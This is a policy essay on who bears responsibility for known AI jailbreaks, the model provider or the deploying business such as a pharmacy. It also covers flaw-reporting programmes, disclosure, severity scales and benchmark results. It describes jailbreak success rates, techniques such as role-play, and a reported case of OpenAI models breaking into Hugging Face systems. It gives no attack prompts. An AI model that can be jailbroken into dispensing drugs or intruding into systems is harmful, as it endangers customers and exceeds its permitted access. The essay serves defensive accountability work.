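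Deployers know more than the provider about the people at risk. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data and set rules for its doctors. Teichmann observes that the model's maker cannot do this for every deployment. Curl and Rozenshtein make the same point about policy in general, arguing that where a harm depends on context, the companies and people who use the model have more information about it. A provider that hosts its model can see some of the setting, but the deployer nearly always sees more.

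### Why making the choice brings responsibility

The pharmacy chose the setting, but that alone does not show that it should be responsible for the results, since people often are not responsible for the consequences of their choices. Teichmann, a Swiss lawyer, offers four grounds for assigning duties along the chain from model to user: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

The more control a company has over a system's design or operation, the more it must do to prevent harm. The provider is therefore responsible for training the model, and the pharmacy for choosing the setting. The risks divide in a similar way according to what each company can foresee. A provider can foresee that people will try to get help with malware from its model, and the pharmacy can foresee that some customers will try to get medicines without a prescription.

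Under the benefit ground, whoever profits from AI should bear a matching share of the burden. Teichmann gives the example of a bank that saves money by automating credit decisions and should spend some of the savings on safeguards. This supports giving the pharmacy some responsibility, but it doesn't determine what the pharmacy should be responsible for, because the provider profits too. Capability covers skill, money and technical access. Providers have the researchers and computers to test a model thoroughly, while most deployers have to take the model as they find it.

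Capability can conflict with the other grounds. A three-person pharmacy controls its setting and profits from it, but may be unable to judge whether a jailbreak makes its ordering tool dangerous. Teichmann doesn't say how to weigh the grounds when they conflict, but for doubtful cases he suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and has the capability to address it. For a known jailbreak, this test makes the provider responsible for the weakness in the model and the pharmacy responsible for the ordering tool. It doesn't settle how much the provider should help a pharmacy too small to understand the danger.

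Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a Perspective published in the journal PNAS, reaches a similar division by looking at who made which decision. Hilbert, who teaches at the University of California, Davis, describes five layers of human choice behind any output of a machine learning system, numbered from zero:

- Layer 0: somebody decides what the system should optimise.
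- Layer 1: the developer selects the data and trains the model.
- Layer 2: a company picks the use, the audience, the system prompt and the safeguards.
- Layer 3: a user writes a particular request.
- Layer 4: the people using or running the system watch for harm and correct it.

He makes the developer liable for the system's basic tendencies and "known failure modes". The deployer is liable for the choice of application, the exposure of the audience, the safeguards it configures and its claims that the product is suitable. Under his scheme, the developer is therefore liable for a known jailbreak, while the deployer is liable for deciding to expose the public to it.

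Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the process that sets the odds, but not any particular roll. In the pharmacy example, the provider sold a die that comes up badly on 2 per cent of certain rolls. The pharmacy chose to have that die rolled in 18 million conversations a year, with medicine at stake, though it did not choose the bad roll. For Hilbert, how much fault each bears depends on how specific its intention was and on what it knew or should have known.

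In Hilbert's scheme, a clear warning can shift responsibility. If the maker of a die warns that a rare streak will cause damage, whoever keeps rolling bears more of the responsibility. Likewise, a deployer bears more responsibility once it learns of a jailbreak. But a warning alone does not settle who is responsible, because Hilbert also asks whether the maker had a reasonable alternative design. A provider that could easily remove a weakness does not meet its duty just by warning about it.

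The scheme is better at identifying the relevant choices than at measuring each party's share of responsibility. Hilbert says that a jailbreak could shift causal responsibility towards the user or an intermediary, but that a company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate. He also concedes that it is hard to prove each company's contribution when several build one system.

### Deployers with a possible excuse

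Suppose the provider learned of the 2 per cent pattern in March and told nobody, and an attacker used it against the pharmacy in May. If no public source described the pattern, the pharmacy's ignorance excuses its failure to block it, whether or not the provider had a duty to warn the pharmacy.

But the pharmacy should have known that some jailbreak would work, because providers say so openly. It could have planned for that without any technical details by asking what would happen if the model did the worst thing its tools allowed. If the model could ship controlled drugs to a stranger, the pharmacy had a reason to require a pharmacist's approval long before May. A deployer that doesn't know about a particular jailbreak can be excused for not stopping it, but not for building a product that becomes dangerous as soon as any jailbreak succeeds.

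California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, draws a similar line. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that this applies even to a deployer with little insight into how the model works. Air Canada tried a similar argument in the bereavement-fare case when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that others share the fault, or that it could not have foreseen the harm, as a pharmacy that nobody warned could.

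Another deployer may know about the jailbreak but have no safer model to buy. This is less common than it may seem, since FAR.AI's tests found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than two hundredfold. But a clinic that cannot send patient data outside its building has to run an open-weight model, and Davies found those about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones.

The clinic still decides what to connect the model to. SC Media's cybersecurity commentary *Humans are the real AI risk* describes letting an AI agent change production databases with no approval step or monitoring as a business decision, and says the organisation's executives should own the consequences. The clinic can limit the model to drafting letters that a nurse reads, or choose not to use a model at all.

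Not deploying is sometimes the worse choice, because an assistant with a known weakness may do more good than harm if patients would otherwise wait weeks for advice. A clinic that deploys one should be able to explain why, and if its reasons are good, it may deserve no blame even when a jailbreak succeeds. It is also responsible only for what it can choose. Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some small businesses serving customers directly will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. They need a way to pass problems back to the supplier who can fix them.

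A deployer may also say that it relied on the provider's assurances. Suppose the provider told the pharmacy that the pattern succeeds on 0.02 per cent of attempts, when the true figure was 2 per cent. The pharmacy accepted about 7 successful attacks a year and got 730. It should answer for the 7 it accepted, and the provider for the other 723, because the pharmacy had no reason to plan for them. The excuse weakens with time, because the pharmacy would see about 60 successes in its first month, when it expected fewer than one, and could then tell from its own records that the assurance was wrong.

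Most assurances are less specific. A claim that a model is safe is little evidence that an assistant that can dispatch medicine is safe, and a pharmacy that relies on it has skipped the part of the assessment that only the pharmacy can do. The contract may also undercut the claim. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. However a court treats such a clause, a customer who signs it has notice that the provider does not vouch for the model in the customer's setting. A provider that wants credit for its assurances should not disclaim them in the contract.

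A provider that runs its own consumer app is also the deployer, so it has the fewest excuses. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also decides who can use the app, what tools it has and which conversations to interrupt. Curl and Rozenshtein classify companies by what they do because one company can fill several roles. Google appears in their scheme as cloud company, data supplier, model developer and deployer. Hilbert discusses a case that involves no jailbreak. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 630,000 people if the app has 900 million weekly users. Hilbert argues that a company serving them commercially takes on the deployer's layer of responsibility as well as the developer's.

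A company that deploys its own model can see the setting in which the model is used. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain the model, add a classifier or remove a feature from the app. It cannot blame a separate deployer for a slow fix or a separate provider for a careless feature. The two roles are still worth separating because the company may handle them differently. If it uses a filter to protect its own app from a known jailbreak but does not offer that filter to a pharmacy that deploys the same model, the pharmacy has a strong complaint, because the company has shown that the filter is feasible.

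### Why one party should not carry everything

Responsibility is better divided, although giving all of it to one party would be simpler. Teichmann objects that if providers bore every duty, deployers might use AI recklessly because "it was certified by the provider." Providers would also have to restrict the model for everyone to suit its most dangerous use, so the engineering firm would be subject to precautions that only the pharmacy needs. If deployers bore every duty, a thousand of them would each have to work around a weakness that the provider could fix once.

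Economists and lawyers often look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein, who call it the least-cost avoider, describe it as a foundational principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. They also show how hard it is to apply. If an AI system gives plausible but false medical advice and a user follows it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which would have been cheapest. Curl and Rozenshtein cite work by Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen on medical AI, which concludes that neither the developer nor the hospital is precisely the cheapest cost avoider.

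As a starting point, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures and users responsible for deliberate misuse. A known jailbreak is deliberate misuse, but the companies can see it coming. In discussing deployers, Curl and Rozenshtein resolve this by saying that deployers should be responsible for foreseeable failures, and users for sophisticated misuse that deployers could not reasonably anticipate or prevent. Under that test, each public report of a jailbreak moves some responsibility from users to deployers.

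Naming a single cheapest avoider can be a mistake, even when everyone agrees on who it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the provider's fix costs $2 million a year and protects 1,000 deployments like the pharmacy's, which comes to $2,000 per deployment. Removing the ordering tool costs the pharmacy $3,000 a year in lost sales.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
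|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Provider's fix only | $2,000 | $3,650 | $5,650 |
| No ordering tool only | $3,000 | $3,650 | $6,650 |
| Both | $5,000 | $36.50 | $5,036.50 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider here, but total cost is lowest when both parties take care. If the provider pays for all harm, the pharmacy keeps the tool, because removing it would give up $3,000 of sales only to save the provider money. If the pharmacy pays for all harm, the provider has no reason to ship the fix unless customers will pay extra for it. Splitting the loss equally regardless of what each party does also fails, because with the fix in place, removing the tool prevents about $3,600 of harm but saves the pharmacy only about $1,800, which is less than the tool earns.

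Both parties take precautions if each pays for the harm that results when it doesn't. The pharmacy then compares $3,000 of sales with about $3,600 of harm and removes the tool. The provider compares the $2 million cost of the fix with about $3.6 million of harm across its 1,000 customers and ships the fix. The same rule requires almost nothing of the engineering firm, which expects less than one successful jailbreak a year and has no ordering tool to remove. Real parties seldom know these figures, and the result would change with a more profitable tool or a costlier fix. But the example shows why giving each party a duty based on what it controls can work better than any fixed split of the losses.

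Some proposals try to make each party take care while giving victims a simple route to compensation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law under which developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then recover the whole sum from any one of them, and each party's share would depend on its contribution to the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, takes a similar view in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), saying that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

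### Making deployers liable without fault

A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm pays for it regardless of fault, because that party then spends money on reducing harm rather than on procedures that make it look blameless. It proposes making whoever deploys a model fully liable for the model's actions, in criminal as well as civil law, as if the deployer had taken them itself. Under this rule, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the law would have treated OpenAI as the intruder.

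The post uses "deploying" to mean running the model, so the deployer is often not the company that builds the product. In its examples, Anthropic stays responsible for Claude when it runs Claude on Google's hardware, and Google is responsible if it runs Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The author adds in the comments that a company could pay for Claude and let Anthropic take the risk. If the pharmacy bought access to a hosted model, the rule would move its risk to the provider, and the pharmacy would lose its reason to remove the ordering tool. If it ran an open-weight model itself, the rule would make it pay for everything, including a gap in training that it did not create. Who paid would depend on how the pharmacy obtained its model, even though the danger to customers would be the same.

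A rule aimed at companies like the pharmacy would avoid that oddity and would have some other advantages. Victims would not have to prove what a careful pharmacy would have done. The pharmacy would also have to consider whether to offer automatic ordering at all, not only whether it had taken the usual precautions. One commenter on the post argues that if companies pay only when they are at fault, evidence that they knew of a risk can be used against them, so they have a reason not to look for it. A pharmacy that tested its assistant and found the 2 per cent pattern would be worse off in court than one that never tested. Courts can respond by asking what the company should have known, but that works poorly while the field lacks agreed testing standards.

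Several objections from other commenters bear on jailbreaks. One said strict rules would amount to a ban if, as they suspected, nobody can make a model that can't be coerced into illegal acts. Another expected companies to become so cautious that the public would lose much of the benefit of AI. A third feared that companies would have to watch their customers closely if they were responsible for whatever those customers ran on their hardware. The author replied that whoever deploys the model is responsible, not the owner of the hardware, but in the post's examples these are often the same company.

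The author also allows an exception where the model had no way to realise that it was committing a crime. Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, so this exception could cover a large share of these cases. It would bring back a dispute about fault, but about the model's understanding rather than the company's.

Much of the debate compares AI systems to animals. The post's critics accept that a dog's owner should pay for stitches after a bite, but one calls it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Hilbert mentions the law on wild animals, under which whoever chooses to keep one is liable regardless of care. For AI systems of comparable danger, that rule would put all the responsibility on the deployment and use layers. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that a team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center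 sorts AI systems by danger and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. The team compares a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, and the chatbot's owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. It compares a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation.

This kind of grading fits the worked example better than a uniform rule. The engineering firm and the pharmacy use the same model, but only the pharmacy has created a danger to strangers large enough to justify making it pay without proof of fault. But the rule would put no direct pressure on the provider, even though the provider's fix would cut successful attacks on the pharmacy from 730 to about 7.

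### When a rule for deployers alone lowers safety

A rule that binds only the downstream company can also change the provider's behavior. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, prove that setting a minimum safety standard for only that company can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

Their simplest model has a provider and a specialist, such as a pharmacy that adapts a general model for its own use. The provider moves first and brings the product to safety level s₀. The specialist then raises it to s₁. They earn revenue in proportion to the final safety level and split it by an agreed share d. Each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own effort:

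provider's profit = d × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − d) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. A regulator may set a minimum safety level that the specialist's finished product must reach.

Laufer and colleagues set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. With revenue split evenly and no floor, each company contributes 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing, because the specialist must meet that floor and still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work. The provider loses a little revenue but saves its whole cost.

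| Rule | Provider's effort | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but lower floors can do more damage. In this version of the model, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the provider stop investing, and the product's safety settles at the floor. A floor of 0.38 therefore cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the provider does better by carrying on as before, and at or above 0.5 the floor cannot lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors grows as the provider's share rises.

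Floors for both companies can make everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise. This outcome requires a binding rule rather than an informal agreement, because once the provider has invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised.

The proof assumes that revenue rises with safety, each company knows the other's costs, both obey the rules, and the provider would have invested something without the rules. It also assumes that safety is a single number and that a unit added by the specialist is as good as one added by the provider. Laufer and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in a second model, where companies also invest in performance. They solved nearly 50,000 variants by computer and found the same effect when the floor was slightly below the unregulated level. No one has tested the result on real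 AI companies, and a provider with many customers and competitors may have reasons to invest that the model leaves out.

The result also concerns fixed minimum standards, and liability without fault works differently. If the specialist instead paid damages that fell steadily as safety rose, then in the same equations it would invest more and the provider would invest exactly as before, so safety would rise, provided the specialist still made a profit. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that no-fault liability for deployers would backfire as a weak standard does, or that it would get the provider to fix its model.

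For known jailbreaks, the most doubtful assumption is that one company's effort can replace the other's. The pharmacy can add a filter or remove a tool, but it cannot retrain a hosted model. If the provider cut back because a regulator required pharmacies to install filters, the pharmacies could replace only part of the lost protection, so the damage could be worse than in the theoretical model. The remedy Laufer and colleagues propose still applies. A regulator could require providers to block techniques that their competitors already block, and require pharmacies to have a person approve any order for a controlled drug. Providers then could not use the pharmacists' checks as a reason to leave the jailbreak unfixed.

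## Who knows of the failure and who must be told

A deployer can be held responsible for a particular jailbreak only if it knew about it or could have found out, which depends on other people sharing what they know. Once someone reports a jailbreak to the provider, the provider should tell other providers whose models share the weakness, the hosts and deployers that run the model, and eventually the public. In 2026, providers often don't pass these reports on, and the information seldom reaches a company like the pharmacy.

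### Reporting a jailbreak to the provider

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks yielding help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted into the programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit reports to graders who use an unpublished rubric.

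Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government's action against that model. Anyone can use it without signing anything. They can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover weapons.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reason, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found that a user can label an answer unsafe or file a legal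 complaint, but cannot describe the method that produced the answer, and nobody promises to act. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address, but Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to that address received only an automated reply.

Even well-connected researchers have limited influence over how companies respond to their findings. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and he reports that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Researchers without his standing also take a legal risk, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, and companies' protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

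Companies have since improved their programmes for ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its rewards for vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with total payouts of up to $172,000. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix. Businesses that rely on Google's software will therefore be able to read about serious flaws in it, but the published reports won't cover jailbreaks, which the programme excludes.

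### What the confidentiality agreements prevent

Anthropic's weapons-related jailbreak programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither restriction ends when the company fixes the problem, so a deployer, such as a pharmacy, may never learn that a model it used had a serious weakness.

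The agreements may also keep other providers from learning of a jailbreak. A researcher who reports one to OpenAI's programme cannot be sure of being allowed to tell Google, even if it also works on Google's models. Some researchers refuse to sign and instead post their findings on social media, where both providers and attackers can see them.

Security researchers used to accept a limited embargo. They kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the company fixed it, could privately tell other affected parties in the meantime, and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar agreement for jailbreaks. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.

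### From one provider to everyone else

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much members use it. Deployers and most makers of open-weight models are not members.

Everywhere else, the finder has to spread the news. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for shared infrastructure to coordinate reports, and an early version now exists. *FLARE-AI* (2026) surveys 12 reporting systems and finds that the groups receiving reports rarely pass them on to others who need them. Its creators, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.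 With their tool, the finder completes six required fields, and up to thirty if relevant, to produce one report suitable for several developers, coordinators and databases. They released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, with only a few organisations agreeing to receive reports directly.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, reports of a flaw can flow into the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC can then publish a vulnerability note, as it did in VU#667211, and assign the flaw a public identification number, so that deployers hear of it as well as the model's provider.

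Under most other proposals, deployers would find out late or not at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and relevant governments simultaneously, under an embargo. The pharmacy would find out when the embargo ended. CNAS would have two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and authorise any public disclosure. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, comes closer with a proposed confidential channel for AI security incidents and near misses that would notify affected parties (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). The group published the proposal in August as a request for comments.

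Not telling deployers about a jailbreak during the embargo is reasonable if the provider hosts the model and can block the jailbreak within days, since a deployer such as a pharmacy would have nothing to do. It is much harder to defend if the fix will take months and the provider knows that some customers have connected the model to payments or medicines, because those customers could switch off the connected tools right away.

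The provider of an open-weight model cannot patch copies on other people's machines and often doesn't know who has them. A public notice is therefore the only way to reach every deployer, but attackers will read it too.

### Why a provider might stay silent

A written record of a jailbreak can hurt a provider in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If the pharmacy's customers came to harm in May, an email from March would show that the provider already knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this risk helps explain why reports go unanswered. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later retreated. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't show that any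 company ignored a report for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because too few staff handle them, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Ignoring outside reports is also a poor way to avoid a record, because the finder keeps a copy. Fear of creating evidence should have more effect on documents that exist only if the provider writes them, such as internal test results and warnings to customers. If so, it discourages the warnings, which deployers need most. Deployers may not be eager for warnings either, since a pharmacy that has received one can no longer claim it didn't know.

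The other reason for silence is that a detailed warning teaches attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, bases decisions about what to release on whether the information merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort and expertise needed to exploit it. Because published information can't be taken back, the standard for each item was the worst realistic harm it could do rather than the expected harm.

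Keeping a jailbreak secret gives more protection when the jailbreak is hard to find again. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers broke Grok 4.5 cheaply. Hiding one technique for a model like that achieves little, because an attacker can soon find another. Claude Fable 5 withstood the same tests, so a leaked technique would save an attacker considerable money and effort. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for the weakest models, although their makers have the most reason to be embarrassed by it.

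### A warning that helps the deployer and not the attacker

Some people who find jailbreaks already report them without publishing how to carry them out. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a 2026 forum post, describes a jailbreak that worked across several companies' models but leaves out the jailbreak itself. MLCommons publishes overall results for each model and average results for each kind of harm and attack. It withholds the prompts, templates, transformation procedures and code, but lets authorised reviewers inspect them.

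A provider could divide its warnings to deployers in much the same way:

| The warning gives | The pharmacy can then |
|---|---|
| Affected model versions, and since when | Check which version it runs and search its old conversations |
| The kind of harm, such as dangerous text or unauthorised use of tools | Switch off the ordering tool, or decide that it needn't |
| The success rate and the conditions of the test | Estimate how many successful attacks to expect |
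| Whether the attack needs one message or a long conversation | Shorten conversations or limit repeated attempts |
| Whether the technique is public or already in use | Decide how quickly to act |
| The state of the fix and any interim precautions | Decide when to restore the tool |

The provider would keep the exact wording of the attack, reusable templates and samples of harmful output to itself. None of the items in the table would let a stranger reproduce the attack, although a few, such as the affected version and the kind of harm, would tell a determined attacker where to look. A provider could limit this risk by sending the fuller warning first to customers with risky tools and a short one to everybody else. It cannot rely on the warning staying private, because an attacker can be a customer.

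The pharmacy could not use such a warning to build its own filter, because it would have no examples to test the filter on. The provider can solve this by supplying a filter or by running the test against the pharmacy's system. Sending out the recipe would be the worst solution.

Evaluators must also decide whom to tell and when. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, developers get advance notice of a small class of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and those related to cyber attacks or biological weapons. To qualify, a flaw must be reproducible, give malicious people meaningful help and have a specific, feasible fix. The last condition is hard to apply to weaknesses that come from training, since a developer may be able to block the reported technique without fixing the weakness behind it.

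### Grading a jailbreak

Whoever sends or receives a warning needs a common way to describe how serious the jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It applies only to jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities and scores each one on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker must supply the expertise to tell good results from bad.
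- Breadth is the number of targets and kinds of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

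The assessor adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may not lower the level but may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak combines dangerously with another open flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at level 0.

As the Log4Shell example shows, a jailbreak's severity level can fall because other tools have caught up, even though nobody has fixed the model. The level can also rise when the technique becomes public, so a careless warning would make the jailbreak more severe by the provider's own measure.

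Judging a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to available tools makes sense for one jailbreak at a time. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts that when Anthropic tested the behaviour behind Fable 5's suspension, several less capable models could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a fair reason to think this jailbreak gave attackers little. Across the industry, this reasoning becomes circular, because each poorly protected model adds to the available tools and so lowers the severity score of jailbreaks on all the others.

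CNAS proposed its own four axes in June to help governments decide how to respond to a jailbreak. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field or prompts across many fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, including whether people could get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

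In November the Frontier Model Forum released a framework that closely resembles Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026), it scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each axis and gives them a final rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

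| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | None |
| Ease of getting it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length and autonomy of the task | None | None | Depth |

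Depth, meaning how long a conversation the jailbreak needs, is the most useful addition for a deployer. The engineering firm from the earlier example could largely ignore a jailbreak that needs a long conversation, because it uses its model to summarise one document at a time, but the pharmacy could not, because it has a public chat window.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, measures something the other three leave out, which is how many companies' models are affected:

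score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors + 0.15 × share of models + 0.30 × share of subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, carries over to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80 per cent scores 6.95 out of 10. A deployer would learn more from these figures than from the score. Changing vendor may help, for example, but only if the deployer knows which two vendors are unaffected.

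### What the grade leaves out for a deployer

Suppose that a jailbreak makes the pharmacy's assistant send controlled drugs to strangers. Anthropic's scale rates it level 0 because it adds nothing to anyone's hacking ability, yet for the pharmacy the failure is disastrous. A level 4 jailbreak that turns the same model into an expert hacker might do the pharmacy's customers no harm, though it would endanger many other people. The Forum seems to have expected some readers to think that a zero means harmless, since it stresses that a zero means only that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the jailbreak.

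The grade also includes none of the numbers the pharmacy needs to estimate its yearly loss. Discoverability is a rough indication of how many attackers will try, and ease of weaponisation is a rough indication of how often they will succeed.

Software security has already faced this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades, and many organisations used its base score to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber describes research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, because the score ignores whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its score-based repair deadlines with a method that considers these factors.

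Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreaks. It leaves each deployer to adjust the score for its setting and predicts that most won't. It is probably right about small companies, so a provider has a reason to put the information from its warning beside the grade.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers grade reports of their own failures and like to advertise that their models withstand attack, so they have a motive to grade low. A shared rubric helps only partly, because an assessor must still decide how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert.

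### What a deployer can find out by itself

A deployer that nobody warns can still consult public tests. In October 2026, MLCommons published a benchmark that tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The models received the requests first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The reported results cover 11 techniques.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, under attack |
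|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The attacks had the most effect on requests that the models had refused most reliably. A deployer that saw a model refuse a few plainly worded requests about weapons would have learned almost nothing about how it behaves under attack. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for several techniques that only disguise the wording.

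Individual models varied widely around the average. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, but three larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons cannot yet tell whether these larger models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests.

The judge, a group of AI models, was also unreliable. Checked against human labels, it passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark. If they had, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all answers, but it flagged only 11 and 19 per cent. The human-labelled sample must have been harder to judge, so nobody can use its error rates to correct the headline figures. The comparison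 between plain and attacked requests is more informative than either figure alone.

The pharmacy would find other limits in the benchmark. It does not cover closed models, multi-turn conversations or models with tools. It omits specialised advice, including medical advice, because the underlying standard requires only a disclaimer there. MLCommons also withholds each model's results for each kind of harm until it can give reliable margins of error.

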